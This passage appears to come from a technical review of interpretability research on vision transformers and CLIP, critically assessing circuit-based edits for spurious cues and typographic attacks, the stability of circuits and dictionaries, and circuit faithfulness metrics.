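Both groups in the table have land backgrounds, which makes the result hard to interpret. Land pushes the classifier towards "landbird", so removing its influence should help waterbirds on land and slightly hurt landbirds on land. But an edit that made the classifier predict "waterbird" more often would have the same effect. Only results for birds on water could distinguish the two explanations.

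| Group | If the edit removes background evidence | If the edit favours "waterbird" everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |
| Waterbirds on land | Better | Better |
| Landbirds on water | Better | Worse |
| Waterbirds on water | Slightly worse | Better |

A general shift towards "waterbird" is possible, because the random edit seems to have caused one towards "landbird". It raised accuracy on landbirds on land to 1.00 and lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 0.22, so the edited classifier called most birds on land landbirds. The random edit shows that removing just any active features doesn't help. But it is a single comparison, and another random set might have shifted the classifier towards "waterbird".

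Chen and colleagues followed SpLiCE in reporting only these two groups. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026), which changes how a ViT computes attention, reports accuracy by group as well as the weighted average. An edit can change which group has the lowest accuracy, so accuracy on waterbirds on land may not be the worst-group accuracy afterwards.

### Can the Waterbirds gains be compared?

Li and colleagues report that editing concepts with ViSAE improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 48.2%, which is 23.8% more than existing methods. They don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The difference can be large, as in Chen and colleagues' result, where a gain of 23 percentage points is a relative increase of 48%.

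The 48.2% gain in worst-group accuracy that Li and colleagues report is probably in percentage points, but this is an inference from a secondary source. The benchmark site Wizwand lists their method's final worst-group accuracy as 98.5%. If the listing is right, a gain in percentage points would mean a starting accuracy of 50.3%, and a relative gain would mean about 66.5%. The first is much closer to the 48% that Chen and colleagues started from, and the two studies share three authors.

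For comparison, *$A^2$* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 94.0% on a ViT-B for DFR, a method that uses group labels in training. An edit that reached 98.5% on all four groups would be remarkable, but reaching it only on waterbirds on land would be much less impressive, because strongly shifting predictions towards "waterbird" could be enough.

Li and colleagues illustrate their method with an image of a waterbird that the model misclassifies as a landbird with 54% confidence. The four most active concepts are "bird" (7.09), "water" (3.90), "tree" (2.53) and "rock" (2.46). Raising "tree" and "rock" to 5 increases the model's confidence in "landbird" to 94%. Setting both to zero changes the prediction to "waterbird", with 89% confidence.

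The land concepts influence this prediction, since raising and removing them have opposite effects. But "water" is still active after the edit, so the model may have got the right answer from another background cue. Setting "water" to zero as well would show whether the model can recognise the bird itself.

#### A much smaller gain from the same kind of model

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, also edited CLIP ViT-B/32, but without tracing a circuit. They divided the training images by whether the cue was present and selected the SAE features whose average activation was at least τ higher with the cue than without it. They set these features to zero, one layer at a time, and used a validation set to choose the threshold τ.

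Worst-group accuracy rose from 22.43% to 24.61% at best, a gain of 2.2 percentage points, in layer 2. Seven of the twelve layers gave no improvement. With a second rule for choosing τ, which allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%, worst-group accuracy rose to 36.6% in layer 5, a gain of 14.2 points.

The two studies differ too much for these figures to show that SAEs are worse than transcoders, or that circuits find better features than simple averages. Chen and colleagues trained a linear layer on CLIP's output, while Joseph and colleagues evaluated CLIP directly. The models scored 48% and 22% before editing, and that gap is larger than the change either edit made. Joseph and colleagues also edited one layer at a time, whereas a cross-layer transcoder circuit contains features from many layers.

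Li and colleagues' figure also has an uncertain unit, so the three results can't be ranked. A fair comparison would apply each edit to the same classifier, choose its settings on the same validation images, and report results for all four groups.

The best layer to edit may depend on the cue. Joseph and colleagues also tested CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is a misleading cue for gender. Suppressing features for blond hair worked best in layers 7 and 8, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 77.78% to 81.11%. They suggest that a diffuse cue such as a background is easier to remove early, before the network mixes it with other information, and a local cue such as hair is easier to remove later. Two datasets are too few to establish this, but researchers could test it by ablating cue features at several depths for each of the seven ImageNet classes.

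### Removing misleading text

In a typographic attack, a word written on a photograph can make CLIP choose the word's class instead of the object's. This is a convenient test for circuit editing because researchers can add or remove the cue, here the text, while keeping the object the same.

Żukowska and colleagues used Vi-CD to find the connections that carry the text's influence in OpenCLIP. They chose 13 words that work well as attacks, such as "orange" and "espresso". Their search uses the photograph with text as the original and the photograph without it as the corrupted copy.

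They don't ablate the resulting circuit completely. For each component in it, they compute a direction v, the average difference between its normalised outputs with and without text. They then remove part of that direction from the component's output h on each patch:

c = (h · v) / (‖v‖² + ε)

h_steered = h − α · ReLU(c) · v

The number c measures how much of the text direction is present, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. ReLU limits the edit to outputs that point towards the text direction, and α sets the strength of the edit.

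The table gives percentages before and after the edit, averaged over the attack words. "Attack success" is how often the model predicts the written word's class.

| Text | Attack success | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Words in a frame around the image | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

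Żukowska and colleagues report the results at the strength α that cuts attack success by 90%, so the size of that fall was largely their choice. The effect on accuracy is more informative. For the large word, the model loses 1.2 points on ordinary photographs and recovers about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack. For the frame, it loses 7.2 points and recovers less than half.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the larger drop in performance on ordinary photographs after the frame edit to the frame being more intrusive. But those photographs have no frame, so the edit must be removing something the model uses to recognise objects in them. The direction for the frame may include general information about the edges of the picture.

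Steering the same number of connections outside the circuit did not produce this defence. The defence therefore did not come from interference alone, and the connections the search found matter for the attack.

#### Attention heads that read text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, defend CLIP by switching off whole attention heads. They first placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention from the CLS token went to the text. A few heads scored far above the rest, all in the second half of the network. The algorithm then goes through the heads in order of this score:

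1. Set the head's contribution to the CLS token to zero, leaving the patch tokens unchanged.
2. Keep the head switched off if this improves accuracy on photographs with misleading text.
3. Stop when ordinary accuracy has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row have failed to help.

The resulting circuits contain at most 10.1% of a model's heads. Switching them off improved accuracy on ImageNet-100 with added text by up to 22.06 points, while ordinary ImageNet-100 accuracy fell by less than one point. Some improvement was expected, because the algorithm kept only heads whose removal helped on this kind of image. The accuracy gains on other datasets, including real photographs of typographic attacks, are better evidence.

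Hufe and colleagues also varied the heads' attention gradually. The attack weakened when they made the CLS token attend more to itself and less to the patches, and grew stronger when they did the opposite. This supports their account that the heads carry text from the patches to the CLS token, because such heads should have a larger effect when they draw more from the patches.

Hufe and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify the written word from the CLS token only in the second half of the network, but Żukowska and colleagues could weaken the attack by steering connections in the early layers. These results are compatible if the patch tokens process the text first and later heads copy the result into the CLS token.

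#### Why text may be easier to remove than a background

Joseph and colleagues used SAE features to target text in images as well as the cues in Waterbirds. They set 495 of the 49,152 features in CLIP's last layer to zero, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Accuracy on three typographic-attack benchmarks rose from 0.66 to 0.72, from 0.63 to 0.67, and from 0.54 to 0.79. The last gain is far larger than any they achieved on Waterbirds.

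Text may have more separate features in CLIP than backgrounds do. Its features are also easier to find with these data, because the two versions of a photograph differ only in the text, while the water and land images in Waterbirds show different birds. Recognising the objects in ImageNet seldom requires text, so removing the model's reliance on it lowers accuracy only slightly. Accuracy would fall more in a task that depends on reading signs or labels. Hufe and colleagues recommend their edited models only where the danger of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text.

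### What a successful edit proves

Żukowska and colleagues describe their steering results as causal validation of their circuits. The results show that the circuits contain connections that matter for the attack, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. They do not show that a circuit is correct as a whole.

In the freight-car circuit, features labelled "graffiti", "container" and "wheel" all feed the class feature L10#1534. Ablating the graffiti feature tests only one of these three. It would have the same effect if the "wheel" label were wrong or if the circuit were missing an important feature for rails.

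The ablation doesn't test the connection to L10#1534 either. The graffiti feature might raise the freight-car score by another route, and removing the feature would block both routes. Researchers could test the connection by ablating the graffiti feature while holding L10#1534 at its original value. If the class score hardly changed, the feature would be acting mainly through L10#1534, as in the circuit. If the score still fell sharply, the circuit would be missing another route.

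An edit can succeed without identifying a circuit. *No Training Wheels* (2025) computes the average difference in activation between the majority and minority groups of a class, then subtracts this "bias vector" from the residual stream. This improves worst-group accuracy, although the method doesn't identify separate features or the links between them. Better accuracy on Waterbirds therefore isn't enough to confirm that a circuit has the right structure.

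If different circuits all support a good defence, we can't tell from the defence which one best describes the network. Żukowska and colleagues found that repeated searches for the same class give circuits that share only 60% to 80% of their combined edges, and they averaged their steering results over 20 circuits.

A failed edit is also hard to interpret. The feature may be irrelevant, or other features may supply the same evidence after the edit. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, 2026) cites language-model research showing that an interpretable feature isn't necessarily effective for steering. Joseph and colleagues found something similar in CLIP. When they set each of 12,000 last-layer features to a very high value, only 1,322 strongly pushed the output towards a small group of words. They suggest that some of the others may need to act together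 with other features, or may represent things their vocabulary had no word for.

A more demanding test would use the circuit to predict the effects of several edits before running them. Ablating the graffiti feature should lower the freight-car score of a painted wall and leave that of an unpainted train almost unchanged, while ablating the wheel feature should do the reverse. The edge scores also predict the size of each drop. An edit that just made the model generally less likely to predict "freight car" would lower both scores.

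## How far can these circuits be trusted?

If a circuit describes the network, repeating the search with other photographs of the same class should produce much the same circuit. Żukowska and colleagues tested this by running Vi-CD 20 times for each class, with a new sample of 128 photographs each time.

### Twenty searches for one class

They compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard similarity, the same overlap measure that they used for pairs of classes:

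J(A,B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Circuits for the same class had a Jaccard similarity between 0.6 and 0.8, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of different edges they contain together. If two searches for "freight car" each return 200 edges, sharing 150 gives a score of 150/250 = 0.6, and sharing 178 gives 178/222 = 0.8. Two random sets of 200 edges from Vi-CD's graph of 2,041 would share about 20 and score about 0.05.

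The search is therefore far from random, but between a ninth and a quarter of the edges in such a circuit could be missing from the circuit found in the next run. Across the Imagenette classes, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Edges that carry the output of attention heads to later blocks were the least reliable, and most of them appeared in fewer than half of the runs, in both the supervised ViT and CLIP.

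Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy in the model, where several overlapping subgraphs can each recognise the class and a search returns one of them. Alternatively, the search itself may be unstable. They acknowledge in an appendix that small differences in which edges a run keeps can compound into larger ones. The overlap between circuits also rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 photographs to 128, so at least some of the variation comes from small samples.

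Both explanations can be true, since chance differences in the sample may determine which of two redundant edges the search keeps. One could learn more by running the model with only the edges that two circuits share. If accuracy holds, the other edges were unnecessary. If accuracy collapses even though each full circuit works, the extra edges in one circuit must serve the same function as those in the other.

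### Certifying the components

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, keep only the components whose selection doesn't depend on a few photographs. They adapt randomised smoothing, a technique for guaranteeing that a classifier's answer won't change under small changes to its input. Here the "input" is the set of photographs and the "answer" is whether a component belongs to the circuit:

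1. Take 50 photographs of a class and delete each with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20.
2. Run a circuit search on the rest and record which components it keeps.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Certify a component as "in" if the search keeps it more than 95% of the time, and as "out" if the search drops it more than 95% of the time. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves the component out of the circuit.

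(The decision includes a margin for the error of estimating these percentages from 1,000 runs.)

The guarantee follows from the deletions. Suppose someone replaces one of the 50 photographs. In 60% of runs, the procedure deletes that photograph, so the search receives the same input as before. The replacement can affect only the other 40%. If the search kept a component in more than 95% of runs before the replacement, it must still keep that component in more than 55%, which is a majority.

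With deletion probability p and threshold τ, the number of changes that the majority is sure to survive is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this gives r = 1. Two replacements could affect 64% of the runs and reduce 95% to 31%. The default guarantee for images therefore covers adding, removing or replacing one photograph.

The guarantee is also slightly weaker than the theorem states. The proof shows only that a certified component's majority doesn't flip, not that the component stays certified. A component that falls to 56% still has a majority, but a new certification at the 95% threshold would abstain on it.

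#### Accuracy above the model's own

Anani and colleagues tested the circuits by setting everything outside them to zero. The table gives the best accuracy for ResNet-101, a convolutional network, and, in brackets, the share of components in the circuit.

| Photographs | Intact model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings, poses and weather) | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
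| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |

These figures show that the circuits are smaller and more accurate, but not that they are more faithful to the model. The researchers tested each class's circuit only on photographs of that class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles. Removing the channels that support other classes biases a circuit towards its own class in this way. On ImageNet-A, the intact model is right 7% of the time and the certified circuit 94%, so the circuit doesn't reproduce what the model does. Running the crocodile circuit on photographs of other animals would show how much of the gain comes from a bias towards "crocodile".

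The gains also nearly vanish on ViT-B/16, where the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differ by at most about two percentage points on each of the five datasets. The components of these circuits are 9,216 output channels of the MLP blocks, and the method certifies them without testing any links between them.

Certification makes the result repeatable. Forty runs with different random deletions gave circuits with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.973. This isn't comparable with Vi-CD's 0.6 to 0.8, because these runs all started from the same photographs. Certified circuits also generally changed less than ordinary ones when the search was repeated on a different dataset, which is a more demanding test. They were more accurate than circuits chosen by majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so the benefit doesn't come from averaging alone.

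#### Stable cues can still be spurious

For "digital watch", the certified channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the channels on which the method abstains respond to hands and wrists. Certification can thus remove context cues that appear in only some of the photographs, but it cannot expose a cue that appears in all of them. For example, players appear in nearly all of ImageNet's hockey-puck photographs, so a certified puck circuit could consist largely of channels that respond to hockey players.

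Stronger guarantees require more photographs. With 1,000 per class, Anani and colleagues could certify ResNet-101 circuits against 59 changes, and the certified circuits still outperformed the ordinary ones. The extra computation was small, about 2.4 times that of a single search, because they scored each photograph once and reused the scores. Vi-CD tests its edges one after another on a whole batch, so certifying a Vi-CD circuit would probably require 1,000 separate searches.

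### Another dictionary

The nodes of an SAE circuit come from a trained dictionary, which is a further source of variation. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries four times on the same DINOv2 activations, changing only the random seed. To measure stability between two dictionaries, they paired the directions to maximise total similarity, then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. If "wheel" has a counterpart at 0.98 and "container" at 0.95, but the best remaining match for "graffiti" is 0.11, the stability of this three-feature dictionary is 0.68.

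| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| SAE that penalises large activations | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Convex NMF, an older factorisation method | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

Fel and colleagues take the TopK score to mean that roughly half of the concepts survive retraining and the rest are new. But the average would be the same if every direction had turned by about 57 degrees, so it doesn't show how many features survive. Important features can change too. In one run, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had a best match of 0.58 in another run. Changing 5% or 10% of the training data had a similar effect to changing the seed.

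Their remedy is to tie the dictionary to the data. An ordinary SAE can place a direction anywhere in activation space, including where there are no activations. An archetypal SAE makes each direction a weighted average of real ones:

D = WC + Λ

The rows of C are 32,000 typical activations found by clustering. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. Λ is a small correction that the relaxed version adds so that reconstruction doesn't get worse.

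The new dictionaries also did better on tests with a known answer. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object had its own feature. On the supervised ViT, accuracy rose from 83% with a TopK SAE to 96% with a new dictionary. They also looked for the dictionary direction closest to each class's direction in the ViT's final layer. With 32,000 features, the average match was 0.29 for the TopK SAE and 0.50 for one relaxed archetypal version. An ordinary dictionary may therefore lack good matches for the directions that determine the class.

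Some of the stability may come from how the directions are initialised. In the published pseudocode, every direction starts at one of the typical activations in C, so runs that share C begin with the same dictionary. Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that the network uses these features, although the collage results make that more plausible.

The freight-car circuit in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses TopK SAEs, and its graffiti feature, L9#2371, comes from one trained dictionary. Another training run might produce a close counterpart, split graffiti into two features, or combine it with the container in a single feature. A high faithfulness score can't rule this out, because another dictionary could give an equally faithful circuit with different nodes.

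The ablation results depend less on the choice of dictionary. Removing the seven cue features changed the ViT's predictions, and that remains true even if a second dictionary would contain different features. The claim that the network itself divides a freight car into graffiti, container and wheel is less well supported. To support it, researchers could train several dictionaries, trace the same photograph through each, and report which nodes and links recur.

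### Another replacement value

The same circuit can get different faithfulness scores depending on what replaces the activations outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven language-model studies and found that no two tested their circuits in the same way. The studies differed in the replacement value, in whether they ablated whole components or single edges, and in which tokens they changed. When Miller and colleagues retested known circuits with other reasonable choices, the scores often changed considerably.

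The invented example of three attention heads shows why. For one photograph, the wheel head adds 3 to the freight-car logit, the graffiti head adds 1.5 and the rail head adds 2. A fourth head, introduced here, adds 1.5 for every photograph, which brings the total to 8. The next table lists what each head would contribute after four kinds of replacement.

| Replacement | Wheels | Graffiti | Rails | Fourth head |
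|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dataset mean | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Dataset median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Same photograph, car painted out | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Take a circuit that contains only the wheel and graffiti heads. With median replacement, the empty circuit scores 1.5 and this circuit scores 3 + 1.5 + 0 + 1.5 = 6, so

faithfulness = (6 − 1.5) / (8 − 1.5) = 0.69

The same calculation gives the other scores, along with those for a rival circuit of wheels and rails.

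| Replacement | Wheels and graffiti | Wheels and rails |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Dataset mean | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Dataset median | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Same photograph, car painted out | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The first circuit's score ranges from 0.56 to 1.00 depending on the replacement, even though the model and the photograph stay the same. Wheels and rails score highest under the first three replacements, but wheels and graffiti do when the comparison photograph keeps the rails.

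None of these scores is the true one, because each measures something different. As with the zebra, painting out the object measures only the object's contribution, while replacement with a mean or median also counts the background's. Zero replacement even requires the circuit to account for the fourth head, whose output is the same for every photograph. Miller and colleagues point out that the ablation partly determines the task the circuit has to perform.

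Published scores for ViT circuits can't be put in one ranking because the studies test circuits differently. For replacement values, the residual replacement model uses medians, Chen and colleagues use means, Vi-CD uses painted-out photographs, and Anani and colleagues use zeros. Some studies measure a logit and others measure accuracy, and their components range from SAE features to whole attention heads. A fair comparison would test all the circuits on the same model and photographs, and repeat the test with each replacement value.

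### Labels and chosen examples

Most readers judge a circuit by its feature labels, which people write. The researchers who labelled features in the residual replacement model checked one another's labels, but they acknowledge that the work is subjective and that people may interpret the same feature differently. Their examples show how the surrounding circuit can influence a label. They describe L7#518 as a "button-equipped device" in CLIP's circuit for a mobile phone, but as the oscilloscope's buttons in the circuit for an oscilloscope. The same feature is therefore labelled as a kind of object in one circuit and as a part in the other.

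Showing annotators a feature's top classes may add to this problem. It helps them with late-layer features, but an annotator who has just read "freight car" may also be quicker to see part of a train.

Most of the detailed ViT circuits, including those for the apple, the teapot and the freight car, come from one photograph each. The model can use different early features for two photographs of the same class, so the circuit for another freight car might be less clear. Tracing a random sample of photographs, and publishing the confusing circuits along with the clear ones, would show how typical these examples are.

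#### When a graph adds little understanding

Such a sample might give a negative result, as a small test on a language model did. On the forum LessWrong, David described an attempt to explain predictions of GPT-2 small with the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues. The most influential feature just before the output clearly matched the predicted word or symbol for only two of five prompts. Those predictions were a closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the".

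Tracing back from those two features didn't help. In both cases, two of the three strongest upstream features had no clear meaning, and the third stood for casual exclamations. David noted that one could still pick out sensible nodes from such a graph, but that the edges didn't explain why the model made its prediction.

The evidence is limited to five prompts and one small model. The method also used ordinary gradients, which work much less well in ViTs than corrected ones. David concluded that circuits need cross-layer transcoders, citing Anthropic's account of how Claude adds two-digit numbers. The project didn't test this, and cross-layer transcoders can skip steps that the network performs.

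The criticism of the edges applies to vision too. An arrow from "wheel" to "freight car" looks like an explanation partly because we already know that freight cars have wheels, so a reader might find the graph just as convincing if the arrow were wrong.

#### Blind ratings, random circuits and interventions

Researchers have answers to some of these doubts. In the blind ratings for the residual replacement model, students from outside the field agreed with the researchers that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. But the ratings didn't test whether a feature's name, such as "graffiti", was right. New raters could test the name by using it to predict which unseen images activate the feature.

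Clear circuits and interpretable units don't guarantee each other. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza trained ViTs with an extra loss that encourages spatial organisation among the units. The resulting clusters were 2.79 times as causally sufficient as random sets of the same size, but scores for how far each neuron has a single meaning did not change.

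Random circuits are a better check on whether the search has found anything. The residual replacement model's circuits passed this check easily. Żukowska and colleagues made a more revealing comparison using RoCOCO, a benchmark that inserts dangerous words, such as the names of weapons, into captions. The original CLIP model wrongly ranked a manipulated caption highly for 11.7% of ordinary images. Steering along the circuits for three kinds of gun reduced this to about 5%, but steering along the same number of random edges reduced it to about 9%. Roughly two-fifths of the improvement therefore didn't require the right circuit, though without the random control it would have looked like evidence for that circuit.

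Even a successful intervention doesn't show that the graph helps anyone understand the model. To test that, researchers could show people edited photographs, such as a freight car without graffiti or rails without a train, and ask them to predict the model's labels. If people who have seen the graph predict no better than people who have seen only the original photograph and its label, the graph has added little.
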